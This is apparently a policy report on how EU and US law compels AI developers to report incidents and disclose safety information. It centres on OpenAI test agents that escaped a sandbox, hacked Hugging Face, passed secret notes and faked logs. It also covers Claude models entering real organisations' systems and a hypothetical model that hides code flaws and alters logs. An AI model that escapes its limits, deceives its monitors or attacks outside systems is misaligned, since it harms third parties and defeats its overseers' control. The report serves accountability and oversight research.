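By early December both companies had replied. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. The Commission did not confirm this, saying it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

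Both incidents happened during testing, and it is unclear whether the act covers them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question when it reported the requests. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that the tests are therefore not covered. Bloomberg's sources said the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The act gives some support to this view, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may arise from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use.

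The companies' argument is probably stronger for a model that never went on sale, such as the unreleased one that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, than for a test of a model that customers were already using. Virkkunen has called the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), but the EU's courts would make the final decision.

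If the AI Office lost that argument, it could still ask whether the security and risk assessments for a company's released models meet the act's requirements, and many of the same documents would be relevant.

Almost everything the public knows about these exchanges comes from journalists and Virkkunen's speeches. Neither Article 91 nor Article 101 requires the Commission to publish its questions or the companies' answers, and the procedural regulation bars it from disclosing business secrets in most circumstances. The AI Office is a forum in Bovens's full sense, which no American state has yet created for frontier models, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is asking good questions.

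### Who can complain, and who reads the answers

The AI Office has opened three channels for tips, which it promises to treat confidentially. Anyone can use the Complaint Tool, but the Commission describes it as covering AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made its underlying model. People who work with a developer can use the Whistleblower Tool to report possible violations by makers of systems or models. A third channel lets downstream providers report the developer of a model they build on.

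An academic who finds that a developer has published no training summary, for example, doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. She can write to the Office, but she has weaker rights than a downstream provider. If a downstream provider's complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must let that provider comment before closing them. Another route is the Scientific Panel, whose experts can alert the Office to a risk and ask the Commission to request information from a developer.

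The Office may struggle to read everything it can now demand. The Commission said in 2025 that the Office employed more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists. They also work on other parts of the AI Act and on promoting AI in Europe, so it is unclear how many of them can test a frontier model. OpenAI alone made three major releases between July and November 2026, and under the Code each one can lead to a new or updated model report. The Office also has the replies about copyright from more than 30 companies to read.

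An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, says that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories, who include three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. They favour strict enforcement in general, but the design of the law supports their point about declarations. The developer writes the model report, chooses most of the tests and explains why the risks are acceptable. The Office can check those statements by evaluating the model, but this requires specialists and computing power that a request for documents does not.

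The Commission can hire outside experts for an evaluation, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser to support testing. These experts should help with a single investigation, but checking the reports on every frontier model as it comes out would take a larger permanent staff, because a team that needs months to examine one model may finish after the next one is released.

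## Who must be told when an AI model causes or nearly causes harm?

Safety frameworks and model reports describe what a developer expects to go wrong, but American law requires few reports of incidents that have happened. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report even the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### How the Hugging Face attack became public

Between July 11 and 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit software flaws. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained the equivalent of administrator access to one server cluster and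 downloaded four private code repositories. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that 700 agents joined the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, stopped it on its own and announced the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19 an alert about OpenAI's own research systems led its security staff to the agents, and a day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on July 21.

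In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The California Attorney General, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The dates in the technical report partly support both versions. OpenAI's monitoring detected strange activity in its own network, but the company needed Hugging Face's help to recognise that its agents had attacked somebody else.

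OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff traced the breach back to May 7. Around May 26, one of its teams saw an agent reaching the internet when it wasn't supposed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5, they found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI shut down the service, fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Agents were back on the public internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

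Details became public in stages. On July 28, OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack. It published its technical report on August 26, the same day two independent research firms published theirs (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*). Mission Local notes that in early September, Reuters tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. The attorney general's November complaint says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

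It is less clear what the authorities knew and when. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The spokesperson's statement doesn't establish when California's Office of Emergency Services first heard from OpenAI. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

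### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The text that AGORA reproduces lists four kinds, each with further conditions:

| Event | What else must be true | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury results | No reported injuries |
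| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm results, apparently on the scale in the act's definition: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No reported harm on that scale |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | This causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported injuries |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

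These conditions exclude some very serious events. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft unless somebody got hurt. If a model escaped and carried out a cyberattack that cost its victims $900 million, the developer would probably not have to report that either.

Deception is the only kind of incident that doesn't require harm, and it is the closest match to what OpenAI's agents did. They left each other secret messages and, according to Mission Local's account of findings by METR, faked parts of their activity logs. The act excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, which is narrower than KQED's description of the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That evaluation, ExploitGym, was designed to elicit hacking. Some of the agents' behaviour in May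 also took place during training, on ordinary tasks such as completing a spreadsheet.

OpenAI would have a better defence in the act's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk". The act doesn't specify how to measure an increase, and a break-in that injured nobody may not show that a model has become more likely to kill 50 people. But one could also reasonably argue that the risk did increase, since OpenAI itself called the attack "unprecedented" and concluded that agents can now attack well-defended systems without human direction.

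The state's brief public statements don't address these points. The emergency office told Mission Local only that lawmakers had not meant AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident under the act. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). At the August hearing, OpenAI's witness said he could not give "a categorical legal or policy classification" until the company had finished its investigation, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

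So the developer first decides whether an event counts, and the state may never hear about events the developer leaves out. Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but Cal OES has to review only developers' reports.

Even a reportable incident could stay out of public view. The report need only give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. It is exempt from California's public records law, and the annual summaries that start in January 2027 will combine and anonymise the details. The act also doesn't require a developer to tell the victim, which would matter if the victim, unlike Hugging Face, had not noticed the break-in.

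### Deadlines and when they start

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, finds that many rules for frontier models require incident reports but set different deadlines. The table adds the American rule for companies with public investors:

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
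| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety incident, under a law with California's definition of catastrophic risk | 72 hours | The state |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
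| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that a public company judges material to investors | 4 business days | Investors |

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies only to events that qualify. The EU Code covers more kinds of harm and has a category that fits a cyberattack. Lawyers dispute whether the EU's rules applied to OpenAI's tests. If they did, and the attack was a serious breach, the company would have had until about July 25 to report it.

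The date a reporting deadline starts from can matter more than its length. Suppose California's 15-day deadline had applied whenever agents escaped from a test. Counting from July 20, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, the report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after the company disclosed the incident publicly. Counting from May 26, when staff saw an agent on the internet without permission, it would have been due on June 10, a month before the break-in. The deadline runs from when the developer "discovers" the incident, but the act doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

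A regulator that wants early reports must accept incomplete ones. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI did not mention the four accounts on other services and described the research model only as "pre-release", a term it later clarified. California lets developers amend their reports as they learn more.

### When no law requires a report

Outside the state laws, Americans depend on general rules written for other problems. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a September Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), reviews these rules. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. Securities rules protect investors, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents its safety. But a developer that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly if no data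 was breached, no investors or consumers were affected, and no industry-specific rule applies.

For example, a company's engineers might discover that a model in training has been inserting hidden flaws into the company's code and altering the logs to conceal them. They catch it before the code reaches customers, no personal data has leaked, and the company decides that the episode doesn't matter to investors. Federal law would probably not require the company to tell anyone. California would require a report only if the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk, which the company would judge for itself. Other developers training similar models would get no warning.

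Members of Congress have introduced a bill that would make companies report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor calls it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill" (quoted in Merken and Scarcella).

### What Anthropic chose to disclose

Anthropic investigated and disclosed incidents involving its models without any legal duty to do so. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs of its own cyber tests for similar behaviour. Kyla Guru, who manages Anthropic's policy on cyber threats, told the August hearing that the search had found three cases in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. The outside company running the tests had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, and the organisations it broke into had names very similar to those in the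 exercise. Anthropic halted its testing, notified the organisations and asked an outside group to review the incidents.

The company first disclosed such intrusions on July 30 and had disclosed four by September 9. Its own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. The review found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

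SB 53 would probably not have required reports of these intrusions, since nobody is known to have been hurt. Guru also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. If that model was below the act's computing threshold, the law would have encouraged a report but not required one, whatever the model had done.

Disclosures like these prove that a type of incident can happen, and they help other companies look for it, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens. Three intrusions in 141,000 logs is about one in 47,000, but that figure depends on what Anthropic searched for, how many logs came from tests with an internet connection, and whether the search could have missed anything. Nobody can compare it with OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control, because the two companies may have counted different things.

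Silence from other developers is even harder to interpret. KQED warned in late July that the lack of similar announcements from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had no incidents. Meta disclosed one the following month, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Outsiders have also found some incidents. The *Oversight letter to OpenAI* from Rep. Casar's office cites two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol that the UK AI Security Institute revealed in August, and another incident that Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, identified.

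A company that discloses voluntarily also decides what to leave out. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour, but according to Mission Local it limited the study to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. The two organisations also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or fixed the problems. The public therefore got a detailed account of what the agents did but learned much less about how the company handled the warnings in May and June.

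### Should developers have to report near misses?

Before SB 53 became law, the California Report recommended a system for reporting adverse events. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, describes the system as a possible public registry like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have. SB 53 covers very few events that could have caused harm but did not.

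In early December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to change this. *Is one death from AI too many?* (La, 2026) describes the bill's new definition of catastrophic risk, which would require one death or serious injury instead of more than 50. That change has attracted the most attention, but the Hugging Face attack would not have met the new injury threshold, because it caused no known injuries. SB 53 already requires a report when a loss of control injures a single person. A separate provision requiring companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents as a category would make more difference.

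Whether a lower threshold would flood the state with trivial reports, as critics usually object, depends largely on where it is set. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra about 630 times per million tasks. If a company ran ten million such tasks a day and had to report every flag, it would send the state about 6,300 reports daily, and an important one could easily get lost. The number would be manageable if developers had to report only cases where a model had got past the limits of a test or entered somebody else's system without permission. Even OpenAI's 80 or so losses of control would be a modest workload for a specialised office. Developers could report failed attempts as periodic totals.

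Someone would still have to define which incidents companies must report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points to a discouraging precedent, a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition four years after Congress passed it. "Loss of control" could be similarly hard to define, since it might mean anything from an agent ignoring an instruction to hundreds of agents attacking another company. Ziosi and colleagues say that how to sort incident reports is one of the choices California has to make early.

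Aviation shows why near-miss reports are useful. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. In 1976, NASA began collecting confidential reports of such events for the aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe what went wrong, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. People who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for a crime or an accident.

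AI developers could use something similar. Anthropic searched its logs only after reading about OpenAI's incident. If OpenAI had shared its warnings in May or June through a confidential channel, Anthropic and others could have checked their own test environments weeks earlier.

The aviation system would be hard to copy, though. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that rivals could often guess who had filed a report. Pilots report their own mistakes partly to protect their licences. Similar protection for a company could shield it from penalties for reckless testing, so it should probably cover only mistakes that harmed nobody outside the company. Aviation's confidential system also operates alongside compulsory accident reporting and independent investigators, whereas no American body routinely investigates AI incidents. Because confidential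 reporting is voluntary, even a very large collection of near misses can't show how common they are.

Compulsory reporting would avoid that last problem only if companies looked equally hard for incidents. If companies must report only the incidents they discover, a company can avoid reporting by not searching its logs, and one that searches thoroughly looks worse because it has more to report. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive not to search by requiring developers to search their test logs regularly and to state how many logs they searched, how they searched them and how many incidents they found.

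## What can authorities compel under laws not written for AI?

Even without a report under SB 53, California's attorney general could use much older laws to demand OpenAI's records of the attack on Hugging Face. Consumer protection, nuisance and securities laws apply to AI developers as they do to any other business. Officials can use them to obtain internal documents and to punish a company for misleading people, though these laws don't require a safety framework or a system card.

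### How an investigative subpoena works

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or to testify. Many American agencies can issue one during an investigation, before anyone has filed a lawsuit. California's attorney general can issue one without asking a judge. He can demand emails, test logs and internal policies, and require written answers or testimony under oath. He doesn't need proof that the company broke the law. The US Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may investigate just to assure itself that a company is obeying the law.

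The attorney general can therefore ask for the test results behind a developer's summary, even though SB 53 gives the state no power to demand them. But the request has to concern a matter within his authority, be reasonably specific, and seek relevant material. Companies usually start by negotiating for more time or a narrower search. They can also withhold confidential legal advice, which may include much of an internal incident investigation if lawyers ran it.

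If a company refuses outright, the attorney general has to ask a court to order compliance, and the company can be punished for contempt only if it defies that order. Even a weak objection can therefore delay compliance by weeks or months.

The public rarely sees the information that authorities compel companies to provide. California makes it an offence for officials to reveal what they learn from a subpoena, except for limited purposes such as bringing a case.

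The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states were seeking answers about the Hugging Face breach. A company doesn't have to reply to a public demand like this, although any of the states could follow it with a subpoena.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September 2026. He already had some leverage over the company because he had reviewed its restructuring a year earlier. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, he cleared the restructuring under a binding agreement that required security commitments from OpenAI, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

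California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that he wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. He sued on November 16, 47 days after serving the subpoena.

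One of the California Attorney General's complaints is that OpenAI barely answered. He alleges that it produced "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI admitted the 80 or more losses of control, but he alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The public still doesn't know what happened in most of those cases.

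The state can also get the documents by suing. Each side can then demand evidence from the other and question its witnesses, and a judge settles disputes about what either side must hand over. Much of this evidence stays private, but documents that the parties rely on in court are generally public unless the judge seals them.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and a provision that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. Neither the title page nor the introduction mentions SB 53, and the introduction's argument does not depend on it. The state could still use SB 53, because it can treat a violation of another law as an "unlawful" practice.

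Breaking the older law can also cost more. Its maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, but courts have a lot of freedom in counting violations. The maximum would be $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 losses of control once, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million people who received a misleading statement. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications.

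The unfair competition claim depends heavily on a comparison between OpenAI's assurances and its alleged conduct:

| What OpenAI told the public, according to the complaint | What the attorney general alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | For weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources |
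| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later |
| Its sandboxes, the isolated environments where it tests models, were strong enough to contain them | It tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, after leaving out or removing protections |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient |

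No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's technical report supports some of them, since staff let the test continue after a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning in June. But the episode also shows that OpenAI had monitoring, so the state's case may depend on exactly what the company promised. A promise of "constant oversight" is easier to disprove than a statement that the company monitors its tests. The state must show that the statements were likely to deceive people, but not that any customer relied on them.

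California's law on false advertising can cover a company's factual claims about its own operations when the company makes them to promote sales. The state's Supreme Court held this in 2002, ruling against Nike after an activist, Marc Kasky, accused it of making false statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. OpenAI might argue that a blog post about safety is part of a public debate, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising, but the court rejected a similar argument from Nike.

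The nuisance claim doesn't require a false statement. A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air, and a court can order whoever is responsible to "abate" it, meaning to stop or repair it. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) cites an NPR report that the state fears rogue agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks. But the known intrusions affected particular organisations, so the state will have to show that the danger extends to the wider public.

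Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends. In 2017, a California appeals court applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing the dangers, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to the marketing of opioids. California's claim against OpenAI is closer to a traditional nuisance claim in one respect, because OpenAI was running the agents itself, whereas the paint and opioid companies had sold products that other people used.

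OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. Other developers have had similar incidents, which could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but that argument wouldn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misdescribed them.

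Barmann writes that the state wants monetary damages, but the title page lists the relief sought as civil penalties, abatement and an injunction. Damages would compensate Hugging Face and other victims, while penalties go to the government.

Florida had used the same combination of laws in a June suit over ChatGPT's effects on users. The Florida Attorney General's Office is also trying to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable.

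### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has similar powers nationwide under a federal law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

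The FTC also expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. It applied this rule to DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

A developer's safety claims could break the same rule. Suppose a company advertised that its AI agent always asks before spending a customer's money. GPT-6 Astra sometimes made unauthorised transactions in OpenAI's simulated office tasks, even with a policy telling it when to ask. A company with similar results would struggle to defend the word "always".

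In the summer of 2026 the FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and on October 14 it sent each a civil investigative demand, its version of a subpoena. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and the agency planned to send demands to other AI organisations.

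FTC staff can compare incident records with marketing materials. This is the kind of comparison that the Midas Project made, but it uses documents that outsiders can't obtain.

A company has 20 days, or until its answers are due if that is sooner, to ask the FTC to narrow or cancel a demand. These petitions are normally public, which may discourage a company that wants to keep the dispute quiet. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The company's answers are confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests.

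On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands, though the FTC did not name them. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. It had also predicted that it would continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

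There is some reason to worry that the FTC chose Anthropic for political reasons. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which publicly criticised Anthropic the week before the subpoenas. The demands so far don't settle whether the FTC is treating Anthropic unfairly, because outsiders don't know how many people at its competitors must testify. Still, general laws let officials choose their targets, whereas SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a framework.

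The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can get an order, often lasting 20 years, and then seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. For a developer, an order requiring regular outside assessments might matter more than the initial settlement.

### What investors have to be told

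Securities law, the law on selling shares and other investments, can require a company to disclose bad news even if no official asks. Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that covers its finances, business, management, legal disputes and main risks. Investors can sue if the statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the law requires. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

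SEC staff review a registration statement and can ask for changes, but they don't check that it is true. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of its contents. Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft to the SEC on June 1, almost five months before the public could read the filing on October 26.

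Much of the new information concerned money and control. Anthropic's seven founders will hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, will generally elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outsiders who had treated the trust as an independent check on the company can now examine those terms.

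Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, also calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion on hand, and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing. This is much more than the company had told the transparency index about its resources, but the total cost of computing doesn't show how many FLOP went into any one model.

Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. He says the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A regulator could reasonably ask how Anthropic would slow down for safety if it believes that.

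*Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the filing also covers the FTC inquiry, legal liability for AI agents, and models that escaped from tests. Anthropic had already disclosed the escapes, but it had a strong reason to disclose them again, because American courts have allowed investors to sue companies that said a danger "could" happen when it already had.

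The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

Readers disagree about how candid these warnings are. The State of AI, a website, argues that they mean more in a prospectus than in a blog post, because the company is legally liable for what it says there. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is playing down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment as a fairly ordinary problem. His reading seems compatible with the section's length, since a company lists every risk to protect itself from lawsuits, and a long list can still give the worst ones little attention.

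In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and he wants a second prospectus written for the public. This gap arises because the disclosure test is whether a risk is material to investors. Anthropic hoped to raise about $61 billion, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*. If an accident harmed 200 members of the public and cost the company $5 million, investors might reasonably regard it as too small to affect the share price.

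Once a company is public, it must follow the four-day rule for disclosing material cybersecurity incidents. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. The US attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, which it must do "without unreasonable delay". Suppose OpenAI had been a public company when it linked its agents to Hugging Face on Monday, July 20. If it had judged the incident material that day, its report would have been due on July 24. If it had reasonably taken two weeks to decide, the report would have been due on August 7.

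The rule is also poorly suited to incidents caused by rogue agents. It covers incidents that endanger a company's own systems or the information in them. If Hugging Face were a public company, it might have had to report the break-in. OpenAI could have argued that the rule did not cover the damage to Hugging Face, although OpenAI's agents had also taken over one of its own internal services. The rule will cover Anthropic once its registration takes effect, and it already covers Google, Meta and Microsoft. For companies that large, even a serious incident may not be material.

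### Grok and the EU's law on online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, can also apply to AI products. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation of the social network X under the Act. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding the chatbot Grok to its service, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent.

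The act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks of this kind. The Commission can demand documents, inspect a company's premises and fine it up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, twice the maximum for model developers under the AI Act. But X has these duties because it runs a very large platform, so a developer that sold an identical model only to businesses would not have them.

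### When silence is safer than a promise

Laws against deception can give companies a reason to publish less. Suppose two developers have the same weak test environment. One has told the public that staff watch every test around the clock, and the other has published nothing about its tests. If agents escape from both environments, an attorney general can accuse only the first developer of misleading people. SB 53 rewards vague frameworks for much the same reason.

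In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that a company had failed to mention a coming shipping rule that threatened its business. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that silence alone does not violate the SEC's main rule against misleading statements, although a half-truth does. The stricter law on registration statements also penalises leaving out required facts, which helps explain why Anthropic wrote 69,800 words about its risks.

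Nike's case suggests that the threat of liability can stop a company from publishing, though in this instance only for a few years. After losing in California's Supreme Court, Nike cited the case as a reason not to release its next report on working conditions and other social issues. It settled with Kasky in 2003, and in 2005 it published a new report and a list of more than 700 supplier factories. Pressure from critics and customers may have helped bring the reports back. A single case involving a shoe company is weak evidence about AI developers, whose secrets are worth more to competitors.

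A company can be liable for failing to disclose a danger even if it deceived no one. In 1984 the FTC ruled that International Harvester had acted unfairly, though not deceptively, by failing to warn farmers adequately that some of its tractors could spray hot fuel. The failure was unfair because people had suffered serious injuries they couldn't reasonably have avoided. California's nuisance claim against OpenAI is similar in that the state could in principle win even if everything the company said about safety was true.

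These claims need an injury or a danger that officials can prove, though, and both are harder to find when a company discloses little. Subpoenas partly solve this problem. A developer may be free to publish nothing about its failed tests, but once it receives a subpoena for the records, it has to produce them, give a valid legal reason for withholding them, or risk a court order.

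## Who checks that a developer's statements are true?

A subpoena usually comes after something has gone wrong. Outsiders can check a developer's statements earlier by testing the model themselves, and governments can test it before release. Employees can report what they know, and auditors can examine the company's records.

Suppose a developer states that its model's safeguards blocked 99 percent of attacks in a test before release. An outside tester can check the figure by attacking the model, but can't tell how the developer arrived at it. Government testers can also try attacks that draw on classified knowledge of weapons or hacking. An employee may know that a manager had the team repeat the test until the model passed. An auditor with the logs can see when the developer ran the test and whether it left out worse results, but may not know whether the attacks were any good.

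| Check | Access it needs | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | The model, sometimes with safeguards off | The developer or the tester's own funders | Usually the developer | The developer, and the public if the agreement allows it |
| US and UK government testing | The model before release, often with weaker safeguards | Taxpayers | The government, though the developer can refuse | The government and the developer, and sometimes the public |
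| Employee reports | What the employee already knows | Nobody, though the employee may lose a job | Nobody | A manager or a public authority |
| Audits under Illinois law | Internal records, including unredacted documents | The developer | The developer | The developer, with a redacted copy for the state and the public |

### Testing by invitation

Developers choose most of the outside testers who get special access. They also decide which version of the model to share and for how long, as OpenAI did with SecureBio and Apollo. Some testers, such as METR, refuse payment from developers for evaluations but accept free use of their models, while commercial firms charge for the work. Either kind of tester could lose its next invitation by publishing harsh findings.

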